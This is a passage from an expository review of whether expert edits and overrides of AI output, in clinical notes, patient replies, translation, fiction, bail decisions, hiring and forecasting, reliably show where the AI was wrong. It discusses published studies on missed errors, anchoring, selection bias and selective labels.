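Fewer clinicians mentioned accuracy than any other reason. The table shows how many clinicians mentioned each reason, not how often they acted on it, so edits that fix errors could still be common. But the other three reasons can all lead a clinician to change a draft that was already accurate.

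Some of the errors clinicians described were serious. One scribe recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another picked up a discussion of chemotherapy orders when a nurse came in to ask about a different patient. Clinicians also restored things they had asked about but the scribe had left out, such as symptoms the patient denied having.

Billing and insurance explain other additions. An oncologist lists every detail of a consent discussion because the billing rules require it. To get an insurer's approval for an operation, a neurosurgeon has to show that the patient tried physical therapy for a certain number of weeks. Another clinician records how severe an illness is so that the hospital's expected death rate, which reviewers compare with the actual one, is correct. These details may all be true, but a note could omit them and still describe the visit accurately.

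Clinicians can make the same kind of edit for different reasons. One who changes "due to" to "likely due to" may be correcting the scribe's mistake. One interviewee complained of saying "possibly" aloud and finding a definite statement in the draft. Another clinician makes this change because other causes are always possible. A third writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of saying that the patient doesn't have lupus, to protect themselves legally if the diagnosis turns out differently. A developer who wants notes that match the conversation should learn from the first clinician's edits, but the third clinician's edits could teach the model to hedge about things the doctor stated plainly.

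Clinicians make some edits because of the software around the draft. Irvine's record system stores each part of a plan under a particular diagnosis, so clinicians copy and paste text to fit that structure. An algorithm that compares the words of two versions will usually count a moved paragraph as one deletion and one insertion, even if its wording is unchanged. Clinicians also delete passages that repeat information from elsewhere in the record.

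Clinicians adapt to the scribe too. When a patient points to a rash, some now say aloud that it's on the right arm, so that the scribe can record it. Others summarize the whole visit before the patient leaves. These habits improve the drafts even if the developer never improves the model, so a fall in editing over several months may partly reflect what clinicians have learned.

These interviews explain edits in general, but we can't use them to determine the reason for any of the 713 units. Most interviewees were also heavy users, with more than 50 visits recorded by the scribe, so we can learn little from this sample about clinicians who tried it and gave up. As Lin and colleagues found with their business experts, people's accounts of their standards can also be a poor guide to the judgments they make.

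### Nine percent of the words

Many developers and hospitals want a measure of draft quality, and the amount of editing is easy to collect. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report both editing and errors from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Because of technical problems, the researchers had editing figures for only 960 individual notes.

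In those notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. But the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They all used the same scribe, so differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain the whole range, although the scribe may work better for some specialties and ways of speaking than for others.

The physicians also reviewed 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They found that 18.0% omitted something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% included real information from the visit that was wrong or attributed to the wrong person. Four drafts (1.1%) showed bias that might lead to unfair treatment. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error they rated 4 or 5 on a 0-to-5 scale of potential harm. One draft wrongly said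 that the patient had diabetes, and another that the patient should stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

Fixing errors like these adds little to the edit distance, as with the wrong dose in the discharge summary. Deleting "has diabetes" from a 300-word note changes less than 1% of it.

Heavy editing doesn't necessarily mean that a draft was bad. The ear, nose and throat doctors at Davis gave all 26 drafts they reviewed a perfect score, yet they edited more than any other specialty, changing a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes. Family doctors changed only 8.3%, though some of their drafts scored as low as 1.8 out of 4. The comparison is rough because the pilot had only three ear, nose and throat doctors, only 21 of their notes had editing figures, and Taylor and colleagues didn't match the two measures note by note.

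The company that supplied the scribe divided the number of word changes by the length of the final note, so the formula also counts excess words in a draft more heavily than the same number of missing words. Cutting 100 words from a 300-word draft gives 100/200, or 50%, while adding 100 words to the same draft gives 100/400, or 25%. Yet omissions were the most common problem that the physicians reported.

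A physician may also have signed an unedited note without reading it carefully. In experiments with known errors, experts missed some of them. Taylor and colleagues treat a change in the share of unedited notes as a possible sign that physicians have become less vigilant, which is more sensible than counting every unedited note as a success.

Drafts with serious errors can also get high quality scores. Each draft starts with four points and loses at most one for each type of error, so a draft whose only error could cause imminent serious harm still gets 3 out of 4. A hospital would learn more from the number of drafts with dangerous errors than from the median score, which was a perfect 4.

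### Translation and fiction

Editors can check a clinical note against the patient's record. Literary translation leaves much more to the editor's judgement, because a sentence can be accurate and grammatical and still sound wrong to a native speaker. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied how professional translators revised Google Translate's output from English into Sinhala, the most widely spoken language in Sri Lanka. The translators could improve the style but didn't have to. GPT-5.2 labelled the main change in 200 edited sentences from each type of text.

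| Main change | News | Wikipedia | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.5% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| Grammar, punctuation and similar | 68.0% | 33.0% | 20.5% |
| Style | 19.0% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Complete rewrite with the same meaning | 5.5% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

Wijesiri and colleagues combine the last two rows and describe 49.5% of the literary edits as purely stylistic. Two examples show such preferential edits: a translator replaced the English loanword "Spider" with the native Sinhala word, and a translator changed a literary form of "know" to a spoken one. By contrast, a translator who changed "screamed" to "sobbed" was fixing an error, because the character sobbed in the English original.

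Each label records only the main change in a sentence, so edits labelled as style may not be purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked the labels on 100 literary sentences and unanimously confirmed 73% of them, but only 65% of the style labels. Of the 31 sentences that GPT-5.2 had labelled as style, they reclassified three as accuracy and one as grammar by consensus. The estimate that about half of the literary edits were stylistic is therefore plausible but approximate.

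Translators made about 25 edits per 100 words to Google Translate's literary drafts and about 8 to its news drafts. The literary drafts probably were worse, since accuracy problems account for a larger share of their edits. But the threefold difference doesn't measure how much worse, because many of the additional edits may reflect how much freedom a literary translator has.

Translators also differ in how they use this freedom. Wijesiri and colleagues point out that when edits conflict, each is often defensible, so a developer can't clean up the data by finding which translator was wrong. They suggest asking translators to separate necessary corrections from optional improvements as they work. This would record information that no one can reliably extract afterwards, but it would also make the task less like ordinary translation.

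In fiction, even necessary and optional edits become harder to tell apart. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 writers with formal training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction written by three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers made 8,035 edits, most often to fix awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%).

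One writer objected to the phrase "seem to", saying it was "not technically wrong it's just inelegant". Cutting an inelegant phrase from a discharge summary would be a preferential edit, but elegance is much of what a writer is supposed to judge in a short story, so he may have found a real fault.

The standard for inventing facts also differs between fiction and clinical notes. One writer replaced a vague phrase about unsaid words between characters with the detail that the woman hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black, which gives the scene a specific source of tension. A doctor who added a comparable detail to a clinical note without evidence would be falsifying the record.

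Writers who share a standard can still apply it differently. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they marked overlapped with a score of 0.57, where 1 means complete overlap. The score fell to 0.23 when a match also required the same reason for the edit. All three disliked a comparison of some numbers to an unsolvable riddle. Two called it a cliché, but one of them wrote simply that the numbers stared back, while the other substituted a new image of the numbers racing upwards. The third called it unnecessary and deleted it. Their agreement is good evidence that the phrase was bad, but it doesn't show what should replace it.

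The amount of editing was again only weakly related to quality. The writers rated each paragraph before editing it, and after Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted for how strict each writer was, the correlation between rating and edit distance was −0.31. That is almost the same as the −0.32 that Gröner and Chiou found among ordinary users. If the relationship is linear, differences in the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation in edit distance.

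Chakrabarty and colleagues could test whether the edits were improvements, because other readers can judge prose without a patient's chart. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by a writer and one edited by a language model. Three writers judged each paragraph. They had never worked on it and didn't know which version was which. The judges put the writer's version first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they clearly preferred edited text.

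This is better evidence than the clinical records provide, since the person who made the edit didn't judge it. But it mostly shows what people with this training like, because all the judges came from the same group as the editors and had already learned the same list of faults. Ordinary readers might have been less bothered by the clichés.

### Drafts that never reach the log

An edit log contains only the drafts that someone edited. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes with edits, so their finding that 27.3% of edit units involved medication doesn't mean that 27.3% of drafts had a medication problem. At Davis, about one note in seven had no edits, and the same sampling method would have excluded them.

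Much of the selection happens before any editing, when experts ignore a draft and write something else. In a New York study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts. A log that compares only the used drafts with the replies clinicians sent would leave out the other four-fifths.

Leaving out unused drafts can make a system look much better than it is. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies and 400 contain a serious error. Clinicians use 40 of the bad drafts and 154 of the good ones, or 19.4% in total. The developer sees only those 194 drafts, of which 21% contain a serious error, although the true rate is 40%. Even if the developer fixes every problem in the log, the model may still fail on the kinds of messages for which clinicians had stopped using it.

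Ignored drafts aren't necessarily bad, however. A doctor who can answer a question in five words may type them before reading a three-paragraph draft. Counting every ignored draft as a failure would introduce a different error, so a developer would have to find out why clinicians ignored at least some of them.

Selection can also hide the worst part of a system. In the Irvine interviews, a psychiatry clinician called the scribe's drafts of the assessment and plan "severely lacking", because so much of the work is inferring what patients mean. Clinicians can choose which sections of a draft to insert into a note, so if psychiatrists stop inserting that section, the log will contain fewer of its failures, and psychiatry may appear to need little editing.

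Frequent users also have more influence on the log. During the Davis pilot, one physician produced 809 notes with the scribe and another produced 10. If a developer gives every note equal weight, the first physician's habits count about 80 times as much as the second's. Those habits may be unusual, since people who like the drafts, or don't mind fixing them, have more reason to keep using the system.

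### The physician's own reply as the standard

A 2026 study at Dartmouth avoided part of this problem by using the physician's own reply to a patient as the standard for judging a model's draft. A developer can make this comparison for every message a physician answered, including those where the physician would have ignored the draft. If the physician writes the reply without seeing the draft, the draft can't influence it. A busy physician who edits a draft, by contrast, may keep a sentence she would never have written herself.

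But the physician's reply is only one acceptable answer. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Her doctor writes, "Better not. Try acetaminophen." A model's draft gives the same advice, explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and tells her when to call back. The draft has a lot of extra text compared with the doctor's reply. The patient might find the draft more useful, or she might prefer the short answer from someone she knows.

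The standard works well if the aim is to save the doctor time by producing what she would have written. It works less well if the aim is to give the patient the best answer, because the doctor may have been in a hurry or wrong, and a model that corrected her mistake would score worse than one that repeated it. Her reply may also depend on something she remembers from the last visit, which the model cannot access.

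The Davis review has a similar weakness. The physicians counted an omission whenever a draft lacked something they would have included themselves. Some of those omissions were dangerous, such as a missing CT scan. Others may reflect how much detail a particular physician likes, so the 18.0% figure combines clinical failures with differences in habit.

Checking whether an edit was right requires comparing both versions with evidence that doesn't come from the editor. Taylor and colleagues propose having several reviewers check AI-drafted notes against transcripts of the visits. A transcript could show whether a doctor said "possibly", or whose transplant the family was discussing. It would help less with facts nobody mentioned during the visit. These are common, since Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain ungrounded edits. To check them, the reviewers would also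 need the chart, the laboratory results and sometimes to ask the doctor.

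## Experiments that check whether the corrections are right

Researchers can independently check a draft and its correction in two ways. They can give experts drafts with errors the researchers already know about, then see which errors remain after editing. Or they can ask people who took no part in the editing to judge both the draft and the corrected version. Either way, each passage falls into one of six groups, which the invented discharge summary illustrates.

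| Draft | Expert's response | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Changed it | Right | The dose goes from 50 mg to 25 mg |
| Wrong | Changed it | Still wrong | "No known drug allergies" becomes "Allergic to codeine" |
| Wrong | Left it | Wrong | "No known drug allergies" stays |
| Right | Changed it | Right | "Pain" becomes "myalgia" |
| Right | Changed it | Wrong | The pneumonia moves to the other lung |
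| Right | Left it | Right | The patient's age stays at 71 |

Known errors are good for measuring what experts miss, but they show little about how often experts make good text worse. Independent judges can assess every case, though they also make mistakes.

### Twenty physicians and four bad drafts

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained a known error. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

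According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the four erroneous drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of them sent the bad drafts without any edits. Together, these figures suggest that roughly a quarter edited the message but left the error in, so an edit to one part of a message doesn't show that the expert checked the rest.

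The unedited drafts matter most for training, because imitation and the cost objective both count them as successes. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error and physicians send four of those 10 unedited. If they also left all 90 good drafts alone, 4 of the 94 unedited drafts, or 4.3%, would contain a serious error. But physicians reword good drafts too. If they left only 60% of the good drafts alone, the share would be 4 in 58, or 6.9%. If they left only 40% alone, it would be 10%, the same as among all drafts, and the absence of edits would be no evidence that a draft was right. An unedited draft is therefore weak evidence of approval, and its strength depends on how often the same physicians reword good drafts.

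After the experiment, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the problem. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and they note that complacency tends to grow as a system becomes more reliable. More than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment contained an error. If the explanation is right, physicians who use a more accurate system may miss a larger share of its errors.

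Some of the misses may not have been due to carelessness, since a physician who hadn't heard of the new vaccination guidance could read the draft carefully and still approve it. Everyone worked from a draft, so the experiment also can't show how many physicians would have overlooked the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch. The experiment included only four errors, all in replies to fictitious patients, so the two-thirds figure is a poor guide to how often doctors miss errors at work.

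### Two kinds of expert and the same translations

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, use independent judgments of each edit. Three commercial systems translated abstracts of research papers from English into French. The papers were about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Sixteen NLP experts revised some of the translations, as did four people whom Minder and colleagues call translators, a category that also includes linguists, students and professors of translation. Annotators marked the errors in each version of 24 translated abstracts that both groups had revised, and classified every change.

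The published percentages include errors that nobody touched. Recalculating from the counts gives the share of actual changes that did some good.

| | NLP experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes made** | 417 | 302 |
| Repaired an error | 61% | 64% |
| Replaced one correct version with another | 24% | 16% |
| Changed an error but left the text wrong | 7% | 11% |
| Spoiled correct text | 8% | 9% |
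| **Errors in the drafts** | 353 | 358 |
| Left alone | 19% | 37% |

The NLP experts made 32% of their changes to text that was already correct, and the translators made 25% of theirs to such text. A developer who treats every change as proof of a faulty draft would be wrong that often. Most of these changes did no harm, but both groups introduced about one new error for every seven or eight they repaired. The translators made fewer changes and left almost twice as many errors in place, but their individual changes were no safer than the NLP experts'.

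Minder and colleagues suggest that translators edited less because they learn to change only what a text needs, and because they may not know the field well enough to see what is wrong. The 131 errors the translators left uncorrected suggest that missing knowledge was at least part of the reason. Abstracts still had an average of 2.6 terminology errors after translators revised them, compared with 1.6 after NLP experts did and between 4.5 and 8.1 in the drafts, depending on the system. One common error was using an everyday phrase instead of a technical term, which a reader can't notice without knowing that the term exists.

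The NLP experts also had weaknesses, including awkward style, omissions and overly literal phrasing. Minder and colleagues conclude that the translators were more faithful to the originals' meaning, but this seems to rest on the proportion of each group's errors that concerned meaning. The translators' versions had 190 errors in total and the NLP experts' had 131, so the translators could have had a smaller proportion of meaning errors without having fewer of them.

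The comparison between the groups is also confounded, because the researchers encouraged the NLP experts to revise abstracts of their own papers. Some of them knew what a sentence should mean because they had written it, so they had an author's advantage as well as a specialist's. Four translators are too few to represent translators in general, and one revision by one of them contained all the critical errors that remained. Minder and colleagues don't report how well annotators agreed on what counted as an error.

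An automatic check would have missed most of the improvement. On a 100-point scale based on the annotated errors, the drafts scored 62, the translators' versions 78 and the NLP experts' versions 87. Scores from COMET, a widely used program for evaluating translations, rose by less than one point for either group across all 337 revised abstracts. A developer who relied on COMET to judge the corrections might have discarded them.

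### Physicians who edited an AI's notes

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which physicians corrected the work of g-AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews a patient by text, then drafts a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and a message to the patient. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, each written around a known condition. Experienced primary care physicians reviewed the drafts, edited them and decided whether to send the message. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had conducted the interview. Other physicians, who had each scenario's correct answers, then rated the notes from before and after editing.

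The edits did not improve the diagnoses or plans by a statistically significant amount. Judging by the reported percentages, editing made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in 4 scenarios, worse in 13 and no different in the other 43. Yet the reviewers believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the sections across all the notes they saw, including some by human clinicians.

One likely explanation is that the reviewers had little to fix. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the scenarios, according to an automated check. Early-career physicians who interviewed the same actors under the same rules were right in 53.3%, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants was right in 63.3%. The reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in 20% of scenarios for the physicians and 17% for the other group, compared with 7% for g-AMIE. So whether corrections help depends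 on the quality of the draft as well as on who corrects it. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced, so reviewers of a current system might find even less to improve.

Many edits also had aims that the raters may not have shared. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasoning behind the diagnosis. A busy colleague might prefer the shorter note, but a rater who wants to see the reasoning would mark it down. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a note serves the next doctor, the patient and the billing office, and that reviewers and raters may have had different readers in mind. They also doubt that the usual standards for judging human notes work as well for AI-drafted ones.

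These explanations are more convincing for the style of the notes than for the diagnoses, because the scenario supplied a correct diagnosis, and replacing it with a wrong one was a mistake no matter who read it. But raters judged the whole list of possible diagnoses, so some of the 13 declines could come from a reviewer who kept the correct diagnosis and cut a reasonable alternative.

Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected notes in which g-AMIE had misreported what the patient said. The reviewers' screen showed the full interview transcript beside the note, so they could check each detail against it. A missing diagnosis is harder to catch because the transcript doesn't contain the diagnosis.

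### How a draft shapes the correction

A draft can influence what an expert writes as well as what she overlooks. *Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's final answer to stay close to the one she started from. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for traces of it by comparing post-edits with translations that people had written from scratch. He measured variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of different words in a text by the total number. Post-edits were 1% to 5% less varied than fresh translations in all six comparisons, and the machine translations were 3% to 11% less varied. Post-edits also kept more of the original language's patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other kinds of word than fresh translations did, though usually fewer than the machine translations.

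Toral did not count how many of the machine's words survived editing. A 2016 study by Čulo and Nitzke, which he cites, comes closer to doing so and found that post-editors' terminology was closer to the machine's than to that of people translating from scratch. He also cites a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither human readers nor a trained program could reliably distinguish post-edits from fresh translations. In two of Toral's three collections, translators were told to edit only lightly, so part of the resemblance reflects those instructions. In the collection where they edited fully, their vocabulary was still 4.8% less varied than in fresh translations.

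*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about much newer systems. It studies translation at Amazon, where the available post-edits are mostly revisions of older systems' output, and argues that these post-edits remain tied to the older systems' vocabulary and sentence structure. A newer model's unedited translations are typically better on most measures, although the post-edits are still better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide. This is weaker evidence of anchoring than a comparison with human translations written from scratch would be, because the old post-edits could be worse for other reasons, such as haste.

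Knowledge of the subject may help an expert correct a bad draft. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, translators' revisions of drafts from the weakest of the three systems also scored low, but NLP experts' revisions did not. The experiment used only 24 abstracts spread over the three systems, so this is only weak evidence.

An expert's post-edit may therefore differ from what she would have written without seeing the draft. If the draft of a discharge summary lists a minor rash first and the pneumonia third, the doctor may correct every fact without changing the order. A model trained on her version will then learn the draft's order, which she didn't choose.

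### When review removes most of the errors

Review can still remove many errors. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own transcript, which they made by replaying the recording at different speeds and consulting the patient's record.

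| Version | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the physician | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct the text. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians, who had other work to do, roughly halved the number that remained.

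These errors were also easier to spot than many of those in Biro's experiment. One physician had asked for a follow-up in three to five days, and the software wrote "neck veins are evaluated". The physicians had dictated the notes themselves, so they knew what the text should say. A language model's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of the draft, and a physician answering a patient's message has no earlier version of her own to compare the draft with.

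O'Kane and colleagues found that serious errors survive review even in simulations, and they suggest that omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to recognize what isn't there. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a physician prescribed oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. Across all the notes, missing words made up 35% of the software's errors and 41% of the errors in the signed versions, a small shift consistent with that suggestion.

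### Planted checks, second readers and answering first

A developer could measure how often experts miss errors by mixing drafts with known errors into their ordinary work, with a safeguard that stops any planted draft from reaching a patient. The developer could then use the catch rate to estimate how many errors the experts missed in real drafts. If physicians correct a third of the planted dose errors, and the log shows that they also corrected 30 wrong doses in real drafts, those drafts probably contained about 90 wrong doses, of which about 60 were sent out uncorrected.

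Judging an individual expert this way takes many planted errors. A physician who catches a third of errors in the long run has a 20% chance of missing all four in a set of four. Even with 30 planted errors, the 95% margin of error on her catch rate would be about 17 percentage points either way. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, because someone who spots a misspelled drug name may not notice a missing diagnosis. Experts who know about the checks may read more carefully than usual. This is good for patients, but the measured catch rate will then be higher than the rate before the checks began. To measure how often experts spoil good text, the developer also has to include drafts that are already correct.

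A second reader will catch some of what the first one missed. Two of Zhou and colleagues' annotators separately marked errors in 33 notes. Both marked 171 errors, and another 158 were marked by only one of them. Zhou and colleagues report that each annotator missed about 22% of what the other had found, but these totals imply closer to a third. At that rate, if their misses were unrelated, neither annotator marked about 10% of the errors. Most of the errors that only one annotator marked were minor changes to everyday words, so the two probably did better on clinical details.

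A second opinion helps less when readers are as fallible as Biro's physicians. If each physician independently misses two thirds of errors, two will both miss 44% of them, and three will all miss 30%. The true figures would probably be higher, because a case that looks like a stomach bug to one physician is likely to look like one to the next.

Combining different kinds of expertise may therefore work better than adding more experts of the same kind. The NLP experts left 19% of translation errors uncorrected and the translators left 37%, so if the two groups missed errors independently, only 7% would remain after both had revised the text. Minder and colleagues don't report how many errors both groups missed, although they could have counted them because both groups revised the same drafts. A second reader will also introduce errors into some correct text, so someone still has to choose between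 the two versions where they differ.

Checks and second readers don't remove anchoring if everyone starts from the same draft. One remedy is for the expert to give her own answer before she sees the draft. A physician could read the patient's message, write down the most urgent possibility and what the patient should do, and then open the drafted reply. If she has written "possible clot, go to the emergency department", she is unlikely to approve a draft that recommends rest. Her initial answer also gives the developer a judgment that the draft couldn't have influenced.

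None of these experiments tested that remedy. Vedadi and colleagues estimate that reviewing g-AMIE's work took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation, and answering first would use up some of that saving. Answering first is also more practical for a single decision than for a whole clinical note. A physician who has already answered may stick to her answer even when the draft is right, so the developer should record both her answer and the draft, and find out later which was correct.

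## Overrides compared with later outcomes

When an expert overrides an AI recommendation, later events sometimes show who was right. For example, if software recommends jailing a defendant until trial and the judge releases him, the court can see whether he returns. His behavior is independent of the judge's opinion, so it can reveal a mistake that all the judges in a court share, which a panel of colleagues would probably miss. But a sound decision can turn out badly by chance, and usually nobody finds out what would have happened if the expert had followed the recommendation.

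### Outcomes that nobody sees

The record contains outcomes only for the option that somebody chose, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released.

Suppose software scores 200 defendants and recommends releasing the 100 with the lowest scores. The judge also releases 100, but she detains 20 whom the software would have released and releases 20 whom it would have detained. Of the 80 defendants whom both would release, 8 commit misconduct, meaning that they miss a court date or the police arrest them again. Of the 20 she released against the software's advice, 5 do. Her misconduct rate is 13%. The software's rate depends on what the 20 people she detained against its advice would have done if released.

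| Of those 20, how many would have committed misconduct | Software's rate | Judge's rate | Effect of her overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 13% | 5 points worse |
| 2 | 10% | 13% | 3 points worse |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 5 points better |

The court's records look the same in all three cases. An analyst who uses only the defendants on record puts the software's rate at 8 out of 80, or 10%, and concludes that the judge did 3 points worse. That conclusion is too favorable to a judge who jailed 20 harmless people and too harsh on one who spotted ten risky defendants the software had missed.

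### Bail judges against a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes. They studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic American city from October 2016 to March 2020. The software was a simple points system based on facts such as age and previous arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

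From the records alone, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about how each detained defendant would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges by shift, so defendants who came in at similar times got different judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone, so few of their defendants' outcomes were missing. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against that judge's release rate and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score, which gave them the software's misconduct rate at any release rate. They could then compare each judge with software that released the same share of defendants, so that a lenient judge didn't look unskilled just for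 being lenient.

By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and judges overall raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random. Misconduct among the people they released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This suggests that the judges tended to jail the safer defendants, but the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points, so the opposite could be true. The comparison with the software is more certain, because at least 87% of the judges still did worse when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient real judge and assumed the best for the judges about the remaining defendants.

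The other 10% of judges beat the software, and this doesn't seem to be luck. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise. But most judges had too few cases for anyone to identify the good ones with confidence. Angelova and colleagues call a judge "high-skill" if the judge has more than a 10% chance of beating the software. A developer who wanted to train only on the best judges' overrides would have trouble identifying those judges.

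### Hiring managers and demand planners

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, dealt with the missing outcomes by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. The data cover 445 managers and 91,000 people hired after the firms introduced the questionnaire.

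A manager made an "exception" by hiring an applicant while one with a better test rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The managers who made the most exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, which suggests that they weren't overriding the test only when they knew something it had missed. Introducing the test had lengthened the time that workers stayed by about 25%.

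The records don't include job offers, which weakens the evidence. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one turned the job down appears to have overridden the test. Unattractive jobs might get more refusals and also lose workers faster, which would produce the same pattern without any bad judgment by managers. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their result also concerns managers' averages, so many individual exceptions may have been wise.

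Forecasts mostly avoid the problem of missing outcomes. When a planner changes a sales forecast, the eventual sales show how far off the original and revised forecasts were. Suppose the software forecasts 1,000 units and the company sells 1,150. A planner who raised the forecast to 1,200 cut the error from 150 to 50. One who raised it to 1,400 was right about the direction but increased the error to 250.

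Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, made this comparison at four companies. Their earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), describes 66,068 forecasts from 2003 to 2005. The software mostly used exponential smoothing, an average of past sales that gives recent sales more weight. Planners adjusted 19% of the forecasts overall, but the share varied from 8% in one group of retail products to 92% at a food manufacturer.

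Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often harmed it. This makes sense if planners make large changes when they have definite news, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when the number merely seems wrong to them. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and they more often moved the forecast the wrong way. They were also larger, averaging 57.5% of the software's forecast at the three manufacturers, compared with 21.7% for downward adjustments.

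### When the expert knows something the system doesn't

The classic case for an override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 imagined a formula that predicts a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. If we then learned that the professor had just broken his leg, anyone sensible would ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs and the effect of one is obvious.

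The better bail judges seem to have picked up on telling facts that the risk score left out. They overrode the score about as often as the other judges and used the facts in it in almost the same way, but they made different use of the rest of the file, which included details of the charge and signs of mental illness. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about setting bail, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

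Both groups of judges saw the same kind of file, so extra information alone isn't enough for good overrides. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact does much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose files listed aggravating factors, which do predict it. A judge who imagines the defendant leaving town may see an out-of-state address as a good reason to override the prediction. She rarely learns whether she was right, because a defendant she detains can't leave.

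Overrides can also help when the software malfunctions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. A glitch set some of the inputs to zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

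Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that the glitch had scored too low and around 30% of the others. After the investigations, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families scored too low and for 15% of the others. So the workers caught many families whose risk the software had understated, but they did less well when it overstated risk. The software flagged some calls so strongly that a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate, and workers investigated 66% of these. They still investigated 57% of the calls that were flagged this way by mistake.

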